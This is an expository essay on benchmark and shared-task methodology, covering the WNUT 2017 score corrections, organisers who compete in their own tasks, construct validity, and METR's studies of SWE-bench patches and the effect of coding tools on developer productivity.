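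The organiser should also archive every system's outputs and its score on each case, together with the scoring program. Teams may not want others to study their failures, and patient data may limit what can be published, so the organiser should settle permission in the entry conditions. Nissim and colleagues propose making the main competition a "public track", where teams may use any data or software that others can obtain afterwards, with a separate track for teams that can't share. This would help later researchers rebuild the systems, but the strongest entries might end up in the separate track.

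Some teams withdraw because they fear a low rank, so Parra Escartín and colleagues suggest that organisers could report only the top half of the ranking. That may keep more teams in, but if the public archive also leaves out the bottom half, nobody can find out whether the metric underrated any of those systems. Listing the lower entries without team names would avoid much of this problem.

### Correcting a test after the event: WNUT 2017

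Participants will find errors once they study the results. Parra Escartín and colleagues describe an "adjudication phase" at the end of a typical shared task, when participants can raise problems and check their scores. The organiser needs to decide beforehand how long this phase lasts and how to handle errors found later.

In 2017, seven teams competed at WNUT, a workshop on informal online text, to find unusual names in social media posts and label each as a person, place, company and so on. *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition*, by Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues, defines the task's two metrics. Entity F1 counts every occurrence of a name, while surface F1 counts each distinct pair of name and type once. A system that recognises "London" as a place fifty times therefore gets credit for it once on surface F1.

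The organisers announced scores on 2 July, in *WNUT17 Shared task results* (Derczynski, 2017). Two weeks later, they reported in *wnut17* (Derczynski, 2017) that a bug had made the scoring program ignore the type of name when it calculated surface F1. When participants checked the new scores, one couldn't reproduce them, and Gustavo Aguilar, from the winning team, listed five formatting and labelling errors in the answer key. The organisers corrected the key as well and published their last table on 23 July, in *wnut17 final scores / camera ready deadline (Monday 7/24)* (Derczynski, 2017).

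| Team | Entity F1, 2 July | Entity F1, final | Surface F1, 2 July | Surface F1, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UH-RiTUAL | 41.90 | 41.86 | 66.59 | 40.24 |
| SpinningBytes | 41.76 | 40.78 | 57.98 | 39.33 |
| SJTU-Adapt | 41.22 | 40.42 | 60.00 | 37.62 |
| Arcada | 40.09 | 39.98 | 56.60 | 37.77 |
| FLYTXT | 38.10 | 38.35 | 57.64 | 36.31 |
| MIC-CIS | 36.90 | 37.06 | 50.38 | 34.25 |
| Drexel-CCI | 26.81 | 26.30 | 59.92 | 25.26 |

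The order on entity F1 didn't change. On surface F1, Drexel-CCI fell from third to last, probably because it had found many names but given them the wrong type, and Arcada rose from sixth to third. Kendall's tau between the two surface rankings is 0.33, although the same team won both times. When he announced the bug, Derczynski wrote that the ranking "remains roughly the same", which was true only of entity F1.

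The organisers considered freezing the original data and issuing a second version, but decided to replace the original because two datasets and two scoring programs would make future comparisons harder. This was reasonable with seven entries and no published papers yet, but it caused some confusion. The corrected key kept its old file name, and one participant's scoring run failed on 24 July, the day the final papers were due, because it used the old file. One copy of the task paper also gives the test set size as 1,070 names and another as 1,040, although their score tables are identical.

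Replacing the old test with a corrected one would do more damage on a leaderboard with years of published scores, since new systems would face a different test under the same name. The organiser of such a leaderboard should give the corrected test a version number, rescore every archived output and show both sets of scores. Systems with no archived output will be missing from the new table. A prize can stay with the team that won under the answer key in use when the adjudication phase closed, even if another team wins under a later version.

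### Organisers who compete

An organiser who enters the competition may have seen the test data early or chosen a metric that suits their own system. Some researchers consider it unethical for organisers to take part. Parra Escartín and colleagues note that others point to languages with so few specialists that the organisers are among the only possible participants.

In their review of about 100 shared tasks, Nissim and colleagues report that organisers took part in 5.8%. (Their table lists 56 organiser teams beside 910 others, which also makes 5.8%, so the figure may be a share of teams.) Tasks with a competing organiser had 3.5 participants on average, compared with 12.1 for teams with no company involved. To compare ranks across tasks of different sizes, they calculated

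normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of teams − 1)

which is 0 for first place and 1 for last. Organisers averaged 0.08, and teams with no company member averaged 0.52. In a field of three or four, 0.08 means that the organisers usually won.

Nissim and colleagues suggest that this could be because few teams compete. That alone can't explain it, because a team placed at random averages 0.5 on this scale however many rivals it has. Organisers may know the subject better than the few teams that enter, and companies also did well, averaging 0.22 to 0.23. We can't tell from these figures whether organisers did well because of their expertise or their early access to the data.

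Nissim and colleagues would allow organisers to compete as long as both the overview paper and the system description disclose it. Disclosure is easy, but readers still can't tell how much the organiser benefited. A stricter policy, which *BIAS* gives as an example, lets members of the organisers' institutes take part but keeps them off the leaderboard and bars them from prizes. This seems the better default, because the field still learns how well their methods work. *BIAS* also warns against letting the people who annotated the test data prepare extra training data for only some of the teams, as has happened. In the 2018 survey, only 6% of imaging tasks had a published policy on whether organisers could compete.

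### Whether practice has improved

Researchers have recently written similar guidance for tests of language models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, mostly from leading conferences, and turned its recommendations into a checklist on defining the ability being tested, choosing tasks and metrics, and interpreting results. Benchmark designers can publish their answers as an appendix, with a reason for each item they skip. Zhu and colleagues' checklist covers tests of AI agents, and the BenchMarker toolkit automates some checks for multiple-choice questions. Designers can use a checklist to show what a test omits, but they can complete it without fixing the test.

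Medical imaging has had such rules for longer, and surveys from before and after allow a rough comparison:

| | Up to 2016 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of test cases | 20 | 102 (2018–2023) |
| No reason given for the metric | 77% of tasks | More than half of competitions (2018–2022) |
| Annotators' expertise unclear or unreported | 19% of tasks | 27% of tasks (2018–2023) |

The growth in test sets is the clearest improvement. Part of it reflects a shift away from outlining structures, which made up 70% of the earlier tasks and 39% of the later ones. But even the later outlining tasks had a median of 72 test cases. With the standard deviation of 0.10 used above, going from 20 cases to 72 cuts the smallest detectable gap in Dice from about 0.06 to 0.03. The surveys don't show how much of the growth in test sets is due to MICCAI's rules.

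Reporting has improved less. *BIAS* covers the instructions given to annotators, but *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) found that 76% of the MICCAI competitions registered in the previous two years had not reported any. Organisers also depart from approved plans. Reinke and colleagues found that only 40% of peer-reviewed challenges released their data under the licence the conference had approved. Registration makes it possible to detect such departures, but somebody still has to compare the plan with what the organisers did.

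In the 2023 doctoral thesis *Eliminating flaws in biomedical image analysis validation*, Reinke concludes that the new measures substantially raised the quality of challenges at MICCAI and at ISBI, another imaging conference. Reinke helped develop those measures, so this judgment is informed but not independent. None of these surveys tested whether rankings have become more stable. That would require repeating the 2015 re-ranking on recent challenges, with their results for every test case.

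## Do leaderboards measure progress in the intended ability?

Even if an organiser takes all these precautions, a higher score may not mean more of the ability the task is named after. Researchers have argued about this for decades. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation methods, mostly from language research, the oldest from 1981. They sorted the papers' criticisms into 22 kinds and found that many recent criticisms of language-model tests repeat older ones.

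### Three claims behind a high score

Someone who cites a leaderboard may mean that system A beats system B on the test, that A is better than B at the ability the test is meant to measure, or that the field has advanced. People often switch between these claims, but each needs different evidence.

Running systems A and B on the same items with the same scoring program, and finding a gap larger than chance would produce, is enough to show that A beats B on the test. Showing that A is better at the intended ability also requires its lead to hold on other tests of that ability, with items from other sources and in other formats, and not to come from a shortcut or from practice on similar questions. A claim that the field has progressed requires running old and new systems on the same items, preferably ones written after developers trained both. A ranking that includes old and new systems can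 show that the newer ones are ahead, but not by how much.

Suppose the best system scored 60% on a test two years ago and today's best scores 80%. If half the test items leaked into the new system's training data, it might get 95% of those right and 65% of the rest, which averages 80%. The new system is probably still better at the intended ability, but if the two halves are equally hard, the improvement is about 5 points instead of 20.

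The field may have improved even when a leaderboard ranks two systems in the wrong order. All of today's top ten may be far better than anything from five years ago, even if the order within the top ten is mostly noise. Schlangen (2020) complained in *Targeting the Benchmark* that papers usually don't explain why a better score counts as progress, "and progress towards what".

### The common task method

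Defenders of leaderboards point to how research went without them. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the IBM speech researcher, Liberman (2010) recalls how John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, helped to shut down research on machine translation and speech. A 1966 report by a committee Pierce chaired persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later, Pierce wrote that speech researchers relied on "glamour" and "deceit" to attract money. By his account, they typically built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, so nobody learned anything that the next group could use.

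Jelinek's group at IBM answered this by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test data with an automatic metric. When Charles Wayne restarted DARPA's speech programme in 1986, he used the same method to compare competing research groups. Liberman calls this the common task method. The statistician David Donoho later listed its ingredients as public training data, a set of enrolled competitors and a referee who scores their entries.

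Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the method gave newcomers a defined problem and the data to work on it, and gave competing groups common goals. It also let DARPA show steady gains, which justified decades of funding before there was a successful product. Liberman credits it with letting many small improvements add up, without any major breakthrough, until speech recognition and machine translation were "quite workable".

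This history is good evidence that the method helped researchers discard bad ideas and keep their funding. It is weaker evidence that the method caused the progress, because computers and datasets also grew enormously over the same decades. Progress may also be easier in fields where a program can score the results, whether or not anyone holds a competition.

More recently, Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind ImageNot, has argued that anyone who believes progress in AI is real must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. He makes this argument in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In the essay, he accepts nearly every criticism of benchmarks, including that they encourage gaming and reward narrow research. Machine-learning researchers also put test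 data on the internet, against statisticians' advice to keep it locked away.

The essay's explanation is that rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. For example, image researchers often tested designs on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 and moved the best ones to ImageNet, which took far more computation to train on. CIFAR-10 only had to put the designs in roughly the right order, even if a design that scored 90% there scored differently elsewhere. Later checks found that the order was largely right.

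This supports the claims that one system is better than another and that newer systems are better than older ones, but not the use of a score to measure how capable a system is or how fast the field is improving.

Hardt also thinks the defence is weaker for language models, because nobody outside the developer knows how much a model practised for a test, and because rankings that combine many tasks are sensitive to irrelevant changes. Evaluation also gets harder when the systems under test are at least as good as the language model judging them. An organiser can combine a few human judgments with many from the judge model and correct statistically for its bias, but in this case even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would. An organiser with 500 human judgments could get at most the precision of 1,000, however many judgments the model adds.

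### Narrow tests and broad abilities

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of a general ability, such as "visual understanding" or "language understanding". They accept the common task method in its original setting, where a test of speech transcription, for example, can closely resemble the work that people want the system to do. The paper's title refers to a *Sesame Street* book about a museum billed as containing everything in the world, with rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall".

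One of their two main examples is ImageNet, which its creators presented as an attempt to map the whole world of objects. Its categories came from 12 branches of WordNet, such as fish, fruit and musical instruments. WordNet is an English dictionary database made for another purpose. In one version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Other researchers found that searching for images in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures, even for "spice".

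The other example is GLUE. Its creators asked colleagues for proposals, received 30, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing, awkward file formats or scores that were already too high. About half the remaining tasks involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. All were in English, and the creators had not chosen them according to a theory of what language understanding involves. Even so, when a Microsoft model passed the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

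These details are strong evidence against claims like Microsoft's, but they don't show that GLUE ranked systems in the wrong order. An arbitrary set of tasks can still rank systems correctly if the same systems tend to do well on all language tasks.

Raji and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that no dataset could measure a general ability, so adding more tasks would not help. A finite sample can support a general conclusion, but only if someone can say what population it comes from. One can sample "photographs uploaded to Flickr in 2012", but it is much less clear what the population of all language-understanding tasks would be. Raji and colleagues recommend testing systems on specific, practical tasks and using methods that show how a system fails, such as error analysis or removing one component at a time.

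*Measuring what Matters* suggests that the problem is common. Of the 445 benchmarks it reviewed, 78% defined what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% offered any evidence of measuring the intended ability. The paper gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score may not predict how it handles problems with larger numbers.

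### Repairing the benchmarks

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agreed that evaluation was broken for many language tasks but wanted to repair the tests. They required a benchmark to be valid, have reliable labels, contain enough items to detect meaningful differences, and discourage systems with harmful social biases.

By their standard for validity, a significantly higher score should be a good reason to believe that one system does the task better than another. A clear improvement should also appear on any other reasonable test of the same task and the same kind of text. This standard is easier for a benchmark to meet than measuring a general ability, and researchers can check whether a benchmark meets it by collecting new data.

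Reliable labels matter partly because reasonable people disagree about the right answer. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most American English speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have said yes. A model can learn from the training data which answer most annotators give, so it may score higher than individual people, who answer from their own reading, without understanding the sentence any better.

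The number of items becomes harder to satisfy as systems improve. Going from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of a system's errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. Under the sample-size formula for two systems, the first gap takes about 9,400 items to detect if exactly one system is right on 12% of them. If such disagreements fall to 1.2% along with the error rate, the second gap takes about 94,000. (Bowman and Dahl put the increase at a hundredfold instead of tenfold, but systems that rarely make errors also have fewer items to disagree on.)

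They argue against the popular fix of keeping only the items that an existing model gets wrong. Suppose models A and B each fail 200 of 1,000 items and share 100 of those failures. On a benchmark made from A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although both score 80% on the full set. A developer can therefore score higher by building a model that makes different mistakes, even if it makes just as many. The filter also removes items that test skills the existing model has mastered, so the benchmark no longer tests whether a new model has them.

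Bowman and Dahl admit that they know of no simple test for validity. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, points out that better labels alone don't show that a benchmark is valid, because a benchmark without errors may still fail to predict anything outside itself.

### Users who want different things

Even when a test is valid and its ranking is sound, the top-ranked system can still be the wrong one for a particular user. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) uses the economic idea of utility, the benefit a person gets from a product. Most leaderboards rank systems only by accuracy or a similar measure, but users also care about cost, speed, fairness and how well a system handles unusual input.

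For example, suppose model X answers 95% of requests correctly and costs $10 per 1,000 requests, while model Y answers 90% correctly and costs $1. If a correct answer is worth v dollars to a user and a wrong one nothing, the net benefit from 1,000 requests is

X: 950v − 10

Y: 900v − 1

X is the better choice only when a correct answer is worth more than 18 cents. A shop that sorts customer emails and values each correct answer at 5 cents gains $37.50 with X and $44 with Y. A law firm that values each correct answer at a dollar gains $940 with X and $899 with Y. Both users can agree that X is more accurate and still rank the models differently.

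Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that competition for first place affects what developers build. On one task, a simple word-counting model might score 78%, an older neural network 81% and the leading model 92%. Some users would be happy with a small, fast model that scores 85%, but developers would gain little on the leaderboard by building one.

They propose that leaderboards require developers to report each model's size, speed and energy use, and let users re-rank the models by choosing how much each metric counts. An organiser who wants one ranking for a group, such as game developers, could ask its members how much they would pay to cut response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds, or infer their preferences from the models they already use.

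Custom weights don't help if the accuracy column measures the wrong thing. They also let a developer advertise whichever weighting puts its model first. But publishing the separate measures takes little work and is compatible with the common task method. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) proposes bringing the method to engineering, with a chart of each entry's scores under conditions such as noisy or scarce data and an optional average.

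### What evidence of validity would look like

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They don't treat validity as something a test either has or lacks. They collect several kinds of evidence for a particular interpretation of the score. For SWE-bench Verified, the interpretation might be that systems with higher scores are better at repairing software:

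| Kind of evidence | What to ask | What SWE-bench Verified would need |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the ability? | Tasks that represent the languages, projects and kinds of repair that developers deal with |
| Agreement with other measures | Do scores match those on tests of the same ability more closely than those on tests of other abilities? | Leading systems that also lead on other repair tests, with a weaker match to tests of, say, general knowledge |
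| Prediction of use | Do scores predict results outside the test? | Higher-scoring systems whose repairs maintainers accept more often, or that save developers more time |

The content evidence is mixed. Epoch AI called the set-up realistic because a model receives what a maintainer would see: the problem description and the code before the repair. One set of tests checks that the problem is gone, and another checks that the rest of the software still works. But all 500 tasks come from 12 Python projects. OpenAI also observes that people wrote the original reports for colleagues they could discuss the problem with at length, so the description, the accepted repair and the tests don't always match. The content therefore supports a claim about small, well-described repairs in established Python projects better than one about "software engineering".

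### Agreement between benchmarks

The weakness of validating a new benchmark against an old one is that the old one may be invalid too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) finds that researchers have validated few benchmarks, if any, in this way. It therefore compares groups among 56 benchmarks to test whether those that claim to measure similar things agree with each other and differ from those that claim to measure something else.

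A test should be compared both with a test of the same ability in a different format and with a test of a different ability in the same format. Suppose a multiple-choice reasoning test correlates at 0.7 with a written reasoning test and at 0.9 with a multiple-choice test of medical facts. The first correlation alone would suggest good agreement between the reasoning tests, but the higher second one means the format may be affecting the scores more than reasoning does.

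A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, which is evidence in favour of leaderboards. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and two colleagues analysed the scores of roughly 100 public language models on standard tests and found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation. They could also use results from simpler tests to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, which carry out tasks over several steps. The correlation between benchmarks helps explain how an arbitrary collection of tasks like GLUE could produce a useful ranking.

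However, the shared factor could be general ability or how much practice developers gave their models on exam-style questions. A strong shared factor also makes it harder to argue that a test of common sense measures common sense in particular. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* therefore looks for incremental validity, which means that a commonsense score improves the prediction of some outside result even when the model's general ability is already known.

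Low agreement is also hard to interpret. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, did not necessarily rank higher on Chatbot Arena. Both tests could still be valid, because solving puzzles and pleasing users are different abilities. The mismatch is a problem for anyone who treats both as measures of intelligence.

Agreement among tests can't replace a check against outside results. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied both checks to benchmarks of economically valuable work and found that the two checks gave conflicting results.

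### Would maintainers accept the code?

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, checks SWE-bench Verified against the judgment of people who maintain the software projects. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

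Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

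Some rejected patches were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke another part of the code or didn't solve the problem.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The 68% figure is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's margins leave out. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check, it found a valid patch among the failures for only 1 of 27 tasks, but OpenAI's audit had found many tests that were too strict. If more good patches fail the tests than METR assumed, the gap is smaller.

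The models also had one attempt each, while human developers normally revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it says benchmarks remain useful for comparing models.

The study supports the claim that the field advanced. The oldest model, from June 2024, passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks, and the newest, from September 2025, passed on 63. The rate at which maintainers accepted the models' work also rose, but by about 10 percentage points a year less than the test pass rate. That gap is uncertain, because it shrinks to about 4 points a year, well within the margin of error, when METR leaves out GPT-5, which was not the leading model when it came out.

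Five models are too few to test the ranking properly, but one comparison suggests how it could change. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60. The tests don't measure code quality, which METR found substantially weaker in GPT-5 than in Anthropic's models, so a maintainer might well prefer Claude Opus 4 despite its slightly lower score.

### Trials of coding tools

Even code that maintainers accept may not save developers time. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the human outcomes that AI tools are supposed to improve. Trials of coding tools do measure such an outcome, but their results differ widely.

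*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises two early successes. Developers who wrote a small web server with an AI assistant were 55.8% more productive, and 4,867 developers in three field experiments completed 26% more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that junior developers accounted for most of the 26% gain, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

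METR's first trial, in early 2025, studied such experienced people. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. METR (2026) later repeated the trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. These are the changes in the time that a task took when METR allowed AI:

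| METR trial | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It believes AI now speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

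The first trial could find a slowdown even though the best models at the time could already solve between 40% and 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and the AI succeeds half the time. If prompting it and checking its work takes 20 minutes, the expected time is 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes, a saving of 10. If prompting and checking takes 40 minutes, the expected time is 70 minutes, or 17% more than without AI. The same benchmark score can mean a gain or a loss, depending on how long prompting and checking takes.

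These trials also compare working with AI to working without it, so they can't show whether the first-place model helps more than the fifth-place one, which is what someone choosing from a leaderboard wants to know.

Records of real use allow comparisons between products. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) calculated how often projects accepted pull requests from five coding agents. The acceptance rates, averaged over ten types of task, ranged from 45% for Copilot to 83% for Codex, which had the highest rate in eight of the ten. Codex's lead over Cursor was far too large to be due to chance. But nobody assigned the work at random, so Codex's users may have chosen easier tasks, checked the code more carefully before submitting it, or worked on projects that accept more contributions.

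A leaderboard avoids that problem because every system gets the same items. To test whether its ranking predicts performance in real use, researchers could randomly assign new repairs to several agents and have maintainers review the results without knowing which agent wrote each one.
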